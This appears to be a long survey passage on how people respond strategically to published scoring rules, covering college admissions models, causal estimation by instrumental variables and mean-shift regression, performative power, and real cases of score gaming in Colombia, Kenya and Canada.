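A school that fills a fixed number of places can't have an instability of zero, since a strong newcomer must take someone's place. The instability is exactly one if removing other people from the pool never hurts an applicant the school would have admitted. It can be much higher for a school that wants a balanced group. In Dong and colleagues' example, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has too few cellists, so it fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and turns away two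 bassists, so one application changes the results of three other people.

A school that ranks everyone in a single list has a variability of one, because any successful newcomer displaces the same person, the last one admitted. If a school instead fills half its places by English marks and the rest by mathematics marks, who is displaced may depend on whether the newcomer is good at English or at mathematics.

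Machine-learning models usually score each applicant separately and compare the score with a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues proved that such a model can reproduce a school's decisions on every possible pool of applicants only if the instability is zero, which is impossible when places are limited. A model that ranks the whole pool and picks from the top can reproduce selection from a single list, but not any rule with higher instability or variability.

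They illustrated this with applications to 199 high-school programmes in New York City. They used the programmes' published rules to simulate decisions for the real applicants of 2021 and 2022, trained models on the 2021 decisions, and gradually replaced the 2021 applicants with those of 2022. Accuracy hardly fell for programmes with a single list. It fell more for programmes with several lists, and most for an invented rule with an instability of five. The models also became less accurate for the 2021 applicants they had been trained on, because those applicants now faced different competitors. For rules with no limit on places, accuracy stayed roughly constant.

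A college that publishes one set of weights and admits from the top down is therefore the easiest kind to predict. Applicants can calculate their own scores and need to guess only one more number, the cut-off. The same uncertainty affects advice to people a college has rejected, since the score that would have got them in this year may not be enough next year, especially if many of them follow the advice. (*Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) models recourse when people compete for limited resources.)

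### Two colleges with the same applicants

Most applicants apply to more than one college, and the same test score and grades go to all of them. Vo and colleagues let each college j have its own published weights θj, causal parameters θj* and responsiveness γj, where γj might reflect the college's prestige. Applicants maximise the sum of γjŷj over all colleges, minus the usual cost of effort. Their best response is

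a = Eᵀ(γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂ + …).

One college's weights therefore affect how hard applicants work on the covariates that another college scores. Corollary 3.7 extends the bound to a college i that moves from θi* to θiAO while its rivals keep their rules. The formula is the same as in Corollary 3.3 except for λ. (The main text misprints λ by using the same effort in both of its terms. The version here is from Lemma D.1 in the appendix.) The effort term is now

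λ = γi(θiAOᵀEEᵀθiAO − θi*ᵀEEᵀθi*) + Σ γj θjᵀEEᵀ(θiAO − θi*),

where the sum runs over the rivals. Its first part is the old λ. The sum measures how much more, or less, the work that applicants do for rivals is worth under college i's new weights.

To guarantee that λ is not negative, the corollary requires selection and improvement to align at every college. It also adds a condition on each rival:

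θjᵀEEᵀ(θiAO − θi*) ≥ 0.

In the college example, the vector EEᵀ(θAO − θ*) is (1.886, −0.410). A rival satisfies the condition if its published weights have a non-negative dot product with this vector. If both weights are positive, the weight on the test must be at least 0.22 times the weight on grades.

Vo and colleagues give the example of a rival with causal parameters (0.6, 0.7). The dot product is 0.845 if the rival publishes these parameters and 1.696 if it publishes its own optimal weights under alignment, (0.96, 0.28), so the condition holds in both cases.

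It fails for a rival that weighs only grades. Suppose that only grades affect results at this rival, so its causal and optimal parameters are both (0, 1), and its γ is 1.5, six times the first college's. Applicants then raise their grades by 1.5 standard deviations because of the rival. That increase is worth 1.35 points at the first college under θ*, but only 0.735 under θAO. The difference of 0.615 points is larger than the original λ of 0.457, so λ becomes −0.157 and about 60% of applicants lose some chance of admission.

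| Rival's weights | Rival's γ | λ at the first college | Lose anything there | Bound on losses above 0.1 | Change in every score at the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no rival | – | 0.457 | 23.2% | 12.9% | – |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.25 | 0.668 | 14.2% | 7.1% | +0.211 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.25 | 0.881 | 7.9% | 3.5% | +0.424 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.355 | 28.5% | 16.6% | −0.102 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.157 | 59.9% | 44.1% | −0.102 |

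The fourth row shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. A grades-only rival violates it at any positive γ, but λ stays positive as long as the rival's γ is below 1.12.

In this example, the condition depends on whether the rival rewards the kind of work that the first college's new weights reward more. Vo and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring that applicants care only about colleges whose environments are sufficiently similar, which is misleading here. A grades-only rival's causal parameters are much closer in direction to θ* than a test-only rival's, yet the grades-only rival fails the condition and the test-only rival passes easily.

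The last column of the table illustrates Corollary D.2, which concerns the applicant's chances at other colleges. The rival's weights don't change, so the score it gives an applicant changes only through the applicant's effort, by γi(θiAO − θi*)ᵀEEᵀθj. Under the condition on rivals, this change is never negative, and nobody's chance of admission to another college falls.

For the applicant with baseline (−1, 1), this can make up for the loss at the first college. Suppose the rival publishes (0.6, 0.7), and both colleges have a γ of 0.25 and use the admission function Φ(ŷ). When the first college switches to θAO, the applicant's chance there falls from 0.896 to 0.852, but the chance at the rival rises from 0.836 to 0.883. At the grades-only rival, every applicant's chance falls instead.

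These results depend even more on fixed admission functions than the original bound does. If both colleges have a fixed number of places and all applicants respond alike, what applicants do for a rival does not affect the ranking. If the first college admits the top half, 10.2% of its applicants then lose their places in the switch, whatever the rival does. No applicant's chance at the rival changes, so the applicant with baseline (−1, 1) gets no compensation there.

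### Universities that compete for the same students

Because colleges affect one another's intake, Vo and colleagues also need to assume that the base performance of a college's students is the sum of a part that depends on its own weights and a part that depends on its rivals' weights. A college's best weights are then the same whatever its rivals publish. In a simulation with two colleges, the first did slightly better with its optimal weights than with its causal parameters, whichever of three rules the second used. But the gains of 0.016 to 0.023 grade points were smaller than the standard errors of about 0.029, so the simulation is weak support.

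The assumption is doubtful if students who get into two universities prefer the more selective one. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models this case with students who have an academic ability and a level of soft skills, such as communication, and make no effort to change either. Two universities see the same noisy exam score, which reflects both qualities. Each university gives the two qualities its own weights and admits everyone whose expected quality, given the score, is high enough, so each has a cut-off on the exam. Students admitted to both choose the university with the higher cut-off with probability above one half.

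If most applicants prefer the more selective of two universities, one that is slightly less selective than its rival can enrol more students, who are also better on average, by raising its cut-off a little above the rival's. Suppose both cut-offs are about one standard deviation above the average score, so that 15.9% of applicants clear both, and nine in ten of these choose the more selective university. By overtaking its rival, a university increases its intake from about 1.6% of all applicants to about 14.3%. If the increase in the cut-off is small, the average quality of its students rises only slightly, because the two universities choose from almost the same people.

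Bentley and colleagues' theorem holds the rival's cut-off fixed. But the rival would have the same reason to overtake in turn, and each time one institution overtook the other, more applicants would be left without any offer.

A change in the exam can also reverse which university is more selective. In one example, the first university gives academic ability a weight of 0.9, the second gives it 0.5, and each wants students at least one standard deviation above average on its own measure of quality. The first university has the higher cut-off as long as the exam's weight on academic ability is below about 0.675. Above that, the exam measures what the first university values well enough that the university can accept lower scores than its rival. If students admitted to both always choose the more selective university, the first university then loses all of them and keeps only those who score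 between the two cut-offs. The average ability of its students drops abruptly, even though the exam has become better suited to its purposes.

A university's intake in this model depends on which of two cut-offs is higher, and a sum of separate parts can't express that. A college in such a market would need to know its rivals' rules to work out its best weights, so Vo and colleagues' formula for θAO might not give the weights it would publish. The bound would still apply to whatever weights it published, provided its admission function stayed the same, because the bound concerns offers of admission, not which offers students accept.

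## Estimating the quantities in the bound from data

All the numbers in the college example so far were given. A regulator checking a real college would know the published weights but would have to estimate everything else in the bound: the causal parameters θ*, the matrix EEᵀ, the responsiveness γ, the spread of baselines σ and the steepness L of the admission function. Ordinary admission records are enough to estimate some of these, but estimating θ* requires something close to an experiment.

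### What admission records contain

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | see how fast the admission rate rises with the score | scores and decisions from one round |
| σ | measure the spread of reported covariates | applications from one round |
| γEEᵀ | see how average covariates move when the published weights change | applications from rounds with different rules |
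| θ* | find how a change in covariates changes college grades | college grades, and a way to separate the effect of covariates from the effect of background |

Reported covariates have the same spread as baselines because everyone's covariates rise by the same amount. If some applicants respond more than others, the reported spread also includes those differences. The bound uses γ and EEᵀ only as a product, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate them separately. When the college in the example moves from θ* to θAO, the weight on the test and the average test score both rise by 0.472, while the weight on grades falls by 0.410 and average grades fall by 0.102. The ratios of the change in average to the change in weight, 1 for the test and 0.25 for grades, are the diagonal entries of γEEᵀ. Two rules are enough here because each kind of effort raises only one covariate. If the regulator didn't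 know this, it would need three rules for two covariates.

Vo and colleagues say that the regulator needs θ* to verify the conditions of their bound, which is true if the causal rule is the standard of comparison. The general form of the bound compares any two published rules and doesn't contain θ*. If the college has used both rules and baselines averaged zero each time, λ is the difference between the average scores, 0.820 − 0.363 = 0.457. A regulator who only wants to know how many applicants a change of rule could hurt can therefore skip estimating θ*, which is the hardest step. It still needs θ* to know whether a rule improves college grades.

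The college can find the rule that serves it best by trying several sets of published weights and regressing the average college grade of the students it admits on those weights. This doesn't require estimating θ*, which a regulator would need to judge the rule.

### Why ordinary regression fails

The obvious way to estimate θ* is to regress college grades on test scores and school grades. With enough data, this regression converges to

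θ* + Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, O),

where Cov(X) is the covariance matrix of the covariates and Cov(X, O) is their covariance with the noise. The second term disappears only if the covariates are unrelated to everything else that affects college grades. A supportive family can raise both test scores and college grades, and a factor that does this is a confounder.

In the earlier variant of the college example, each extra standard deviation of baseline test score goes with another 1.2 grade points from unobserved support. A regression on one year's applicants then gives (1.6, 0.9) instead of (0.4, 0.9). Because this estimate points in the same direction as θAO, a regulator who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the college was already publishing the causal rule and that nobody could lose from it. In fact, 23.2% of applicants have a lower chance of admission than under θ*. Collecting more applications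 of the same kind would make the regulator more confident without correcting the error.

### Instrumental variables

Suppose a city holds a lottery for free test-prep lessons. The winners' test scores are later 0.5 standard deviations higher than the losers', and their college grades are 0.2 points higher. The lottery didn't favour pupils with supportive families, so the extra 0.2 points must come from the lessons. If the lessons improved grades only by raising test scores, each extra standard deviation on the test raises college grades by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 points.

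Statisticians call the lottery an instrument. An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It changes the covariate.
- It affects the outcome only through that covariate. Lessons that also taught pupils to manage their time would fail this condition.
- It is unrelated to the unobserved factors that affect the outcome.

Harris and colleagues realised that a published rule can serve as an instrument. Applicants respond to the weights, so the weights change the covariates. In the linear model, the weights affect college grades only through the covariates. If the university sets the weights without regard to who is applying, they are also unrelated to applicants' backgrounds. In Harris and colleagues' setting, the university admits people on a rolling basis and can publish new weights for each applicant. It can use records of past rules or deliberately vary its weights around some reasonable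 rule.

The method is two-stage least squares:

1. Regress the covariates on the published weights. The slope is γEEᵀ and the intercept is the average baseline.
2. Regress college grades on the published weights. The slope is γEEᵀθ*.
3. Multiply the second slope by the inverse of the first, which leaves θ*.

In the college example, the first slope has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal, and the second is (0.4, 0.225). Dividing entry by entry gives 0.4/1 = 0.4 and 0.225/0.25 = 0.9. Shavit and colleagues' experiment measures only the second slope, which is enough to check whether a rule raises college grades on average. Isolating θ* also requires the first slope.

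Applicants can differ in how well their effort pays off, because the first regression depends only on the average of EEᵀ. But rules and outcomes must be linear, and applicants must know the weights and respond to them optimally with squared costs. Harris and colleagues say that an institution should test these assumptions in its own setting before relying on the estimates.

The method also requires that applicants' effort affect college grades only through the reported covariates. In the earlier coaching example, the college grade depended on knowledge, not on the test score itself. If applicants responded to a higher test weight by taking the coaching course, the method would estimate that a test point raises the grade by 0.2 points. If they responded by studying, it would estimate 0.8. Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat unobserved factors as fixed, whereas Shavit and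 colleagues let people change them. If an unobserved feature always equals the observed one, data cannot show whether the two have effects of 1 and 1, or of 0 and 2.

### How much variation the method needs

If the university draws each weight at random, the error in the estimate of θ* is at most of the order of

√(m log(1/δ)) / (σ_θ² √T)

with probability 1 − δ, ignoring some logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of covariates, T is the number of applicants, and σ_θ² is the variance of each weight. Four times as many applicants halve the error. If the university halves the standard deviation of its weights, the formula requires 16 times as many applicants to make up for it. The usual large-sample approximation, in which the error is proportional to 1/(σ_θ√T), requires only four times as many.

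Even the milder approximation requires data on many applicants. Suppose the noise in college grades has a standard deviation of one point and the college varies each weight with a standard deviation of 0.1. The college then needs about 40,000 applicants to estimate the effect of the test with a standard error of 0.05. It needs about 640,000 to estimate the effect of school grades as precisely, because applicants change their grades only a quarter as much as their test scores in response to a change in weight.

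Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on records of 1,000 real students. They set the true effect of the SAT to zero, which they acknowledge may be contentious, and made effort less effective for disadvantaged applicants. The simulated SAT gains averaged about 36 points for disadvantaged applicants and 91 for advantaged ones, compared with an average gain of 46 points between real students' first and second attempts.

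In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, the two-stage estimate converged to the true value at roughly the expected rate. Ordinary regression kept estimating that each extra 100 SAT points raised the college grade by about 0.05 points, however many applicants it used. But the simulation drew the SAT weight from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a spread of 10, so more than a third of applicants faced a rule that penalised higher SAT scores. No college could publish such rules, and a college that made only small changes to its rule would learn much more slowly.

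### Grades for admitted students only

In Harris and colleagues' model, the university observes a college grade for every applicant, but a real university observes grades only for the students it admits. This undermines the use of the published weights as an instrument. A rule with more weight on the test admits more students with supportive families, so the weights are related to background among admitted students, even if the university chose them at random.

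Suppose the college in the variant with 1.2 points of unobserved support admits the top half of applicants by rank. The average noise term of admitted students is then 0.389 under θ* and 0.835 under θAO, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference of 0.446 grade points to the change in covariates. If all the published rules have length 1, the two regressions on admitted students' records give (0.933, 0.9), more than twice the true effect of the test.

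Vo and colleagues reproduced the problem in Harris and colleagues' simulation. The two-stage estimate still converged to the truth when they kept the grades of a random quarter of applicants, but it converged to a wrong value when they kept those of the top-scoring quarter. In their own main simulation, the estimate's error grew as the college became more selective.

The random quarter suggests a simple remedy that Vo and colleagues don't discuss. A college could fill some of its places by lottery among all applicants and use only those students' grades for its estimates. The college would have to accept some weak students, and a small lottery would produce estimates slowly.

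### Mean-shift regression

Vo and colleagues' own remedy keeps selection but makes it cancel out. Their method, mean-shift linear regression, works as follows.

1. The college admits by ranking selection, so that an applicant's chance depends only on their position among applicants scored by the same rule.
2. It publishes weights θ in one round and kθ in another, where k is any positive number other than 1.
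3. It calculates the average covariates and the average college grade of admitted students in each round, and subtracts one round's averages from the other's.
4. It repeats this with weights in other directions, then regresses the differences in grades on the differences in covariates.

Theorem 3.4 states that, in expectation, each pair of rounds satisfies

difference in average grade = (difference in average covariates) · θ*.

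Noise doesn't appear in this equation because rescaling the weights doesn't change the kinds of people admitted. Under ranking selection, an applicant's chance of admission depends only on their baseline and the direction of the weights, and multiplying the weights by k doesn't change that direction. The two groups of admitted students therefore have the same distribution of baselines and noise, and differ only in effort.

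Suppose the college publishes θAO in one round and half of it, (0.436, 0.245), in another. Admitted students' test scores are 0.436 standard deviations higher under the full weights, their school grades are 0.061 higher, and their college grades are 0.229 points higher. If t and g are the effects of the test and of school grades,

0.436t + 0.061g = 0.229.

A second pair of rounds, with θ* and half of θ*, gives

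0.2t + 0.1125g = 0.181.

Solving the two equations gives t = 0.4 and g = 0.9, up to rounding. In Vo and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 applicants per round, the estimate approached the true parameters while the other two methods stayed biased. The estimate's error hardly depended on how selective the college was.

Real intakes also differ by chance. With 1,000 admitted students in each of the four rounds and noise with a standard deviation of one grade point, the standard errors in the example are about 0.16 for the test and 0.58 for school grades. Putting all the weight on one covariate at a time would reduce them to 0.09 and 0.36, but the estimate for grades would still be too imprecise to be much use.

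Chance differences between intakes can reintroduce confounding, since a year with unusually well-supported students has both higher test scores and higher college grades. This matters most when the college changes its weights only slightly. A 5% change in θAO moves the average test score by 0.044 standard deviations, while the averages of two intakes of 1,000 students typically differ by about 0.03 by chance.

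The cancellation also depends on all applicants responding in the same way. In the earlier pool, half of the applicants get only half as much as the others from every kind of effort, and the college admits 37.9% of them under θAO. Halving the weights makes effort count for less relative to baselines and raises that share to 43.9%. If the two groups differ in background, the noise no longer cancels.

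A deeper problem is that the property that makes the comparison fair also gives applicants who want a place, not points, no reason to respond to the rescaling. They would make the same effort in both rounds, so the average covariates would change only by chance and the college would learn nothing about θ*. This objection applies less to Harris and colleagues' method because it also changes the direction of the weights, which matters to anyone who wants a place.

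### A protocol for several colleges

When students choose between colleges, a college's intake depends on its rivals' offers as well as its own. If a rival changes its rule between the two rounds, different students may enrol at the first college, and their average noise terms no longer cancel. The first college can't correct for this using only its own records.

Vo and colleagues' cooperative protocol requires every college to use ranking selection and to rescale its weights in the same two rounds, though each can choose its own multiplier. Each applicant then has the same chance of receiving any given combination of offers in the second round as in the first. If students' choices depend only on which offers they receive, the same kinds of students enrol at each college in both rounds. Theorem 3.8 shows that the equation from the single-college case then holds for each college, with that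 college's own causal parameters.

In simulations with two colleges, both recovered their causal parameters when they rescaled in the same rounds, and neither did when their schedules differed. With three colleges, two kept the same schedule while the third either followed its own or joined them. Joining greatly reduced the third college's error and also helped the other two. Each college can therefore gain from a shared schedule, though a regulator would probably have to set it.

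A multiplier of 1 also satisfies the definition, so a college could run the protocol alone as long as its rivals ranked their applicants and left their weights unchanged. Many colleges keep the same weights for years, so ranking may be the harder condition to meet. A rival that used a fixed cut-off score instead would admit different people once applicants started working harder for the first college.

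### Whether to vary the rules

Past rule changes are the easiest source of variation to obtain, but colleges rarely change their weights at random. A college that gave the test more weight because its applicants had become better prepared would violate the third condition for an instrument. Schools and courses also change from year to year. Deliberately varying the rule avoids the problem of nonrandom changes, but at one rule a year, the mean-shift procedure with two covariates takes at least four years.

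A college could save time by dividing applicants at random into groups and publishing a different rule to each. It would have to publish the rules months before the deadline to give applicants time to respond to the weights, and applicants in different groups would presumably tell each other their rules.

Harris and colleagues recognise that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest that institutions keep the variation within acceptable limits. Their own definition of fairness makes the problem harder, because it requires similar scores for two people who are alike in the covariates that affect the outcome and in their ability to change them. They proved that the causal parameters meet this standard and that other rules can violate it by any amount. For example, if the test has no effect on college grades, any weight on it favours an applicant who can afford a tutor over an otherwise identical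 one who can't. An experiment to find the causal parameters would therefore put some people at an unfair disadvantage under nearly every rule it used.

Rescaling the weights is easier to defend than randomly changing their direction. In the model, rescaling changes nobody's chance of admission, and halving θAO reduces the burden of effort from 0.103 to 0.026. If applicants turned out not to respond, rescaling would have done little harm. Random changes in direction would be much harder to justify to someone who missed a place because of them, unless the changes were small, and estimates based on small changes need very large numbers of applicants.

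### Measuring how far a rule moves people

A regulator could instead measure how strongly an institution influences people, without modelling why they respond. *Performative Power* defines this influence as

P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The sum runs over n people. For each person u, z(u) is their data under the institution's current rule, z_f(u) is the data they would produce under another rule f, and dist is the distance measure the investigator chooses. P is the largest average distance that any available rule could move people's data. If P is zero, the distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues is constant.

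P is a maximum, so the effect of any single change is a lower bound on it. Suppose the college currently publishes θ* and could publish any non-negative weights of length at most 1. Its power is then 0.641 standard deviations, the effect of switching to a test-only rule. A regulator who only saw the college switch to θAO would measure the movement of 0.483 calculated earlier, and would know that the college's power was at least that much.

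The regulator can calculate 0.483 from only the average covariates before and after the switch, provided that the two groups of applicants would otherwise have been alike. It doesn't need to assume squared costs or equal responses. If some applicants raised their test scores and others lowered theirs, the changes would partly cancel in the averages, so the result would still be a valid lower bound.

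*Performative Power* applies the same idea to online platforms. Researchers have measured how many clicks an advertisement loses when it drops from the first position to the second. A platform could swap the top two items for everyone, so the measured effect is a lower bound on its power over what people view. The bound assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on.

An institution's power also depends on people's alternatives. In a model of strategic classification, nobody spends more on changing their features than their surplus from acceptance, which is its value to them beyond that of their best alternative. P is then at most twice that surplus, multiplied by the greatest distance people can move their features per unit of cost. An institution has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, since it can then require as much change as each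 person is willing to make.

Competition can reduce this power to zero, even with only two firms. In the model, each firm sets a threshold on one feature, and people go to the firm with the lower threshold. A firm gains from accepting qualified people, loses the same amount from accepting unqualified ones, and never sets a threshold that would lose it money overall. In an equilibrium where both firms set the same threshold, neither can lower it without losing money. If one firm raised its threshold, people would go to the other instead of changing their features.

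Colleges don't fit this model well because they have limited places, people apply to several at once, and many prefer the more selective one. In Vo and colleagues' model, a rival reduces a college's power only if it makes applicants care less about that college's score. They build this reduction into their simulations by setting each college's γ to one divided by the number of colleges. With ten colleges, each would move applicants a tenth as far as a lone college would, although all ten together could move them just as far by changing their weights in the same way.

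Performative power is an average distance, so it doesn't measure how an individual's chance of admission changes. If applicants couldn't change their covariates, the college's performative power over them would be zero, but replacing θ* with θAO would still lower the chance of admission for half of them. Under ranking selection, if the college went from half of θAO to the full θAO, every applicant would move by 0.440 standard deviations, but no one's chance of admission would change.

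## What happened when real scoring rules were published or changed

According to the linear model, people who learn a rule's weights will do more of what the rule rewards, and everyone's score will rise by a similar amount. Governments and researchers have published or changed scoring rules in Colombia, Kenya and Canada, and people's responses fit some parts of this prediction much better than others.

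### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994, Colombian municipalities began going door to door to find out which families were poor enough for subsidised health insurance. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, a weighted average of its answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but municipal staff ran the interviews and entered the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

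Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. If nobody had manipulated the scores, there should be about as many people just above 47 as just below it. This was true through 1997, but from 1998 on, the number of people fell sharply at exactly 47. The estimated drop, apparently in percentage points of that year's interviews per point of score, was at most 0.08 in each year through 1997, then 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 at its peak in 2001. The later drops are very large, since an average point on a 100-point scale holds about 1% of people.

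Poverty itself doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie, and found no drop at the threshold of 47. The formula doesn't create a drop by itself either, since the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't cluster below the threshold. Municipalities also didn't move on to poorer neighbourhoods over time.

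Much of the manipulation seems to have happened in municipal offices. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% were below the threshold and 91% were interviewed after 1997. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so the people responsible had generally changed the answers and let the program calculate the score.

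Mayors had a motive, because families who gained health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. The drop at 47 was larger in the six months before an election if the previous election had been close. When that previous election was one standard deviation closer, the drop was 0.18 standard deviations larger. Camacho and Conover found no such link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. The finding rests on only 132 observations, but it is hard to explain if families alone were lying. Some families did lie, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview.

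Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The financial impact was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been poor, in which case the altered scores corrected mistakes in the formula. But officials didn't improve anyone's housing or schooling by entering different answers, so this was gaming in terms of the outcome the score was meant to measure.

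The Colombian response is much closer to the behaviour of Hardt and colleagues' Contestant, who aims for the threshold, than to the uniform shift in the linear model. The closest parallel is the jump that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe in New York exam marks while teachers could adjust them. In both cases, someone other than the person being scored could set the result almost exactly, whereas most applicants can push their own score only roughly in the right direction.

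The case also contradicts the assumption that effort helps everyone equally. How far a family's score could fall depended on the local mayor's needs as well as on what the family did. When a family's score fell from 48 to 47, its chance of qualifying rose from zero to one, a jump that no finite L can cover.

It is less clear how much of this the formula's release caused. At about the same time, families were learning that they needed a score of 47 or less, not just an interview, which gave officials another reason to alter scores. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire with a secret formula and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. According to Camacho and Conover, later research by Bottia and colleagues documented manipulation by individuals in this second census too, so secrecy didn't end gaming.

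### A phone experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitates these lenders and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people according to their scores instead. It recorded calls, texts and other phone use, and each week it gave every participant one of three kinds of task at random:

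1. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment and had no reason to change their behaviour.
2. A simple task paid for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
3. A complex task offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The app made its guess using a weighted sum of at most three behaviours.

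For the complex tasks, the researchers also randomized whether participants saw the weights. Those who did could move sliders to see how different behaviour would change their payment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. The app therefore rounded the weights and stated them in plain language, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, which is clearer than the way most real institutions explain their rules.

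The simple tasks are a fairly direct test of the linear model. People changed the behaviours that paid, roughly in proportion to the payment, but they responded less to penalties than to rewards. This matters for rules such as (−0.356, 0.934) in the college example, where the college relies on a negative weight, because the model assumes that applicants respond as strongly to negative weights as to positive ones.

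Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, although this estimate is imprecise. An extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Texts are easy to send, and people control the calls they make more than the ones they receive. In the college example's notation, the entries of E differ greatly, so an institution can't tell from a covariate's weight alone how much the covariate will move.

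People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People's self-reported skill with technology did not explain most of this difference. The premise that everyone responds alike therefore fails even among people recruited in one city.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the weights for the complex tasks. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed people's behaviour would not change. The robust rule used the results of the simple tasks to anticipate how people would respond. The two rules for guessing who had a high income paid the following amounts, in US cents.

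| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on texts sent, which are easy to change, and only slightly less on calls.

Participants who knew only that the app would reward high earners made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in control weeks, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule's weights made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Multiplying the average changes by the weights gives a loss of about 7 cents without disclosure and a gain of about 15 cents with it. None of these changes is statistically significant, but the pattern holds across all the complex tasks. With disclosure, 75% of the estimated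 responses went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% without it.

People who knew only the goal seem to have guessed what a rich person does with a phone, and often guessed wrong.

The next table shows how accurate the rules were, averaged over all the characteristics the app predicted. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

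| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expected if nobody responded | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| predicted by the researchers' model if disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| actual, with weights secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| actual, with weights disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, which anticipates people's responses, had an error when disclosed that was 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. An institution that had to publish its weights could therefore avoid more than half of the loss in accuracy by using the robust rule. For the income rule alone, the robust version's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

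The model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but it greatly overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Participants seem to have exploited the standard rule much less than they would have if they had responded optimally. They had only six days for each task and the payments were small, so people seeking a large loan or a college place might behave more as the model predicted.

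Some people responded more than others, so a high score could reflect either high income or skill at changing phone use, and subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't separate the two. Making more calls presumably didn't raise anyone's income, and the researchers treated each person's true characteristics as fixed. The experiment therefore provides evidence about gaming, but not about whether publishing a rule leads people to improve.

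Even so, it comes close to measuring a distribution map, a measurement that Kehrenberg and colleagues found missing. However, it covers only a few behaviours at a time, and the payments were only a few dollars.

### Canada's points for job offers

Canada selects many of its skilled immigrants through an online system called Express Entry. The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), publishes a formula that gives candidates points for their attributes. According to IRCC's *Express Entry*, the department ranks the candidates in the pool and invites only those at the top to apply for permanent residence. Candidates can see their own scores, but the score they need depends on who else is in the pool.

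For years, a job offer from a Canadian employer earned extra points. CIC News' *New Comprehensive Ranking System for Express Entry* (2016) reported that a senior management job offer would be worth 200 points from November 2016. Other skilled job offers were worth 50, according to the law firm Immigration.ca. To earn the points, many candidates needed an employer with a labour market impact assessment, a government decision on how hiring a foreign worker would affect the Canadian labour market. This made the assessments valuable to people who did not want the job, and a trade in them developed.

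The Government of Canada's *Canada takes action to reduce fraud in Express Entry system* (2024) announced that job offers would stop earning points, to remove the incentive to buy and sell assessments illegally. The change took effect on 25 March 2025. The government also made the trade riskier, with penalties of up to $45,000 for each position, up from $15,000, and a five-year ban for employers who don't respond to inspectors and appear to be misusing the system, according to IRCC's fraud briefing, *CIMM* (2025). Neither document estimates how many candidates had bought their offers, so the scale of the gaming is unknown.

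As in the college example, buying an assessment raised a candidate's score without improving their prospects in the Canadian labour market, but a real offer means that an employer wants to hire the candidate. The government couldn't easily tell the two apart, so it took the points away from everyone with an offer, including those who had found a job honestly.

The change applied to candidates already in the pool, so it is a clear real-world example of the reweighting term. Candidates had the same work history, education and language skills on the day the rule changed as the day before, but someone with an ordinary job offer lost 50 points, and a senior manager could lose 200. Everyone else's score stayed the same, and because the department invites people by rank, some of them moved up in the ranking.

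An invented example shows how the gains and losses divide among candidates. Suppose a tenth of candidates have a job offer worth 50 points, all candidates' other points are spread evenly between 400 and 600, and the department invites the top fifth.

| | Offer worth 50 points | Offer worth nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cut-off | 565 | 560 |
| share invited, with a job offer | 42.5% | 20% |
| share invited, without one | 17.5% | 20% |

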